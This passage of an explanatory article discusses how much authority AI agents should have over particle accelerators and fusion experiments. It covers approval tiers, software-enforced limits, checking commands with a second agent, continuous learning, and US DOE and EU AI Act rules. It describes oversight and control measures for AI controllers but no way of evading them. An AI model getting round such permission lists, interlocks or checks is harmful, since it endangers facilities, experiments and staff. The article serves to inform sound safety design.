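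A beamline might require no approval for reading a motor's position, one approval for a series of scans within fixed limits, and a separate approval for anything that could destroy the sample. Proving reliability is the hard part, because few laboratories could complete the thousands of harmless runs needed on a working accelerator.

People can approve a fast plasma controller's network, target and limits before the plasma starts, but not its individual actions after that. Software then has to enforce the limits. PACMAN does this during a shot, and constrained Bayesian optimisation does it between its slower trials. Trapped-ion experiments use the same approach at nanosecond speeds, with the gate checking the whole pulse sequence before the first pulse starts.

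Stopping an AI controller also requires preparation. Switching off a script is safe if the magnets keep their current settings, but a tokamak controller needs a planned shutdown, which PACMAN still lacks.

### Who should run the accelerator

Physicists disagree about how much authority to give AI. Tennant, at Jefferson Lab, argues that AI should be the main operator of future accelerators. Du and colleagues let agents carry out bounded procedures at the APS while people keep control of the machine.

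A modern accelerator has millions of channels, and changes in one part affect the rest. Tennant expects this complexity to stretch human operators to their limits, so he wants AI to manage it at machine speed. Du and colleagues treat the same complexity as a reason to keep most of the APS installation read-only. Where agents can write, the software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and their limits.

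Tennant would address the danger by designing new machines for AI. They would have more sensors, spare modules and wider safety margins, so that software could work around a fault. He would also pair the accelerator with a digital twin, on which the AI could test an action before taking it on the real machine. People would set priorities, question the system about its decisions and choose between options in unfamiliar situations. He acknowledges that physical repair will be hard to automate, since replacing a superconducting magnet can mean warming it up, opening the vacuum system and aligning the new magnet very precisely.

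His proposal keeps the existing interlocks and machine protection systems. If the AI failed or gave uncertain answers, control would return to conventional software or the machine would go into safe standby. He also suggests that a separate agent check important commands. This would help most if the second agent worked differently from the first, because two copies of one model may make the same mistake.

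The two positions conflict most directly over learning. Tennant wants the AI to keep improving as it operates, within strict safety limits. Du and colleagues allow an agent to adapt within approved bounds during an experiment, but require testing, expert review and a way to undo any lasting change to its procedures. Continuous learning could help a controller adjust as a magnet ages, but it would also change the controller after engineers had tested it, so those tests would be weaker evidence of its safety.

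Part of the disagreement is about timing. Tennant expects AI to take on more complex tasks under human supervision in five to ten years, and only later to operate new machines largely by itself. Du and colleagues describe present practice and expect agents to become more autonomous. For existing accelerators, their approach is better supported, because no published trial has tested an agent with general authority over a working machine. Tennant leaves open what would count as adequate testing for an AI system in charge of a billion-dollar facility.

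### What the rules require

In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) sets safety rules for the accelerators at its laboratories. DOE (2026), the order that took effect in August, requires four things before an accelerator begins commissioning and routine operation:

- a safety assessment document, which analyses the hazards;
- an accelerator safety envelope, which sets the conditions for safe operation and needs the department's approval;
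- a process for dealing with safety issues that no one has yet reviewed;
- a readiness review.

LBNL, the Berkeley laboratory that runs the ALS, applies these requirements to accelerators that operate above 10 million electronvolts, including the ALS, which runs at 1.9 billion.

The safety envelope depends on what the department calls credited controls, which Jefferson Lab's *UITF Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2025) describes as essential for safe operation of its injector test stand. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory uses the same system for a fusion machine. Its *NSTX-U and Accelerator Safety* (2025) lists shielding and access controls that protect against radiation, and alarms that warn of low oxygen where very cold gases could escape.

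These protections are mainly for people. According to the DOE (2022) summary, the previous order was meant to protect workers, the public and the environment. An agent that can adjust magnets but cannot affect the shielding, the access system or the alarms may leave those protections intact. It could still interrupt 40 beamlines for an afternoon, and preventing that is largely the laboratory's own responsibility.

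Giving an agent write access changes how a machine operates. According to an older version of the order (DOE, 2011), the process for unreviewed issues helps keep a facility and its safety documents consistent with each other. A laboratory could use that process to check whether an agent's new permissions affect any credited control. If an agent could change a setting that, under the safety analysis, only a trained operator would touch, the laboratory would need to revisit the analysis.

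The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A neural network that physicists at DESY in Hamburg trained to tune their own accelerator appears to fit that description. A commercial coding agent fits it less well because its developer sells it for many purposes. Under the Act's introductory text, a system not developed solely for research remains subject to the law even when researchers use it. Another exemption covers research and testing before an AI system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

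The Act applies its strictest duties to listed high-risk uses and to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, so a system can fall within the Act without facing heavy duties. Adjusting a research magnet is not a listed use. A laboratory that replaced part of a machine's safety system with AI would have to examine its legal position much more carefully.
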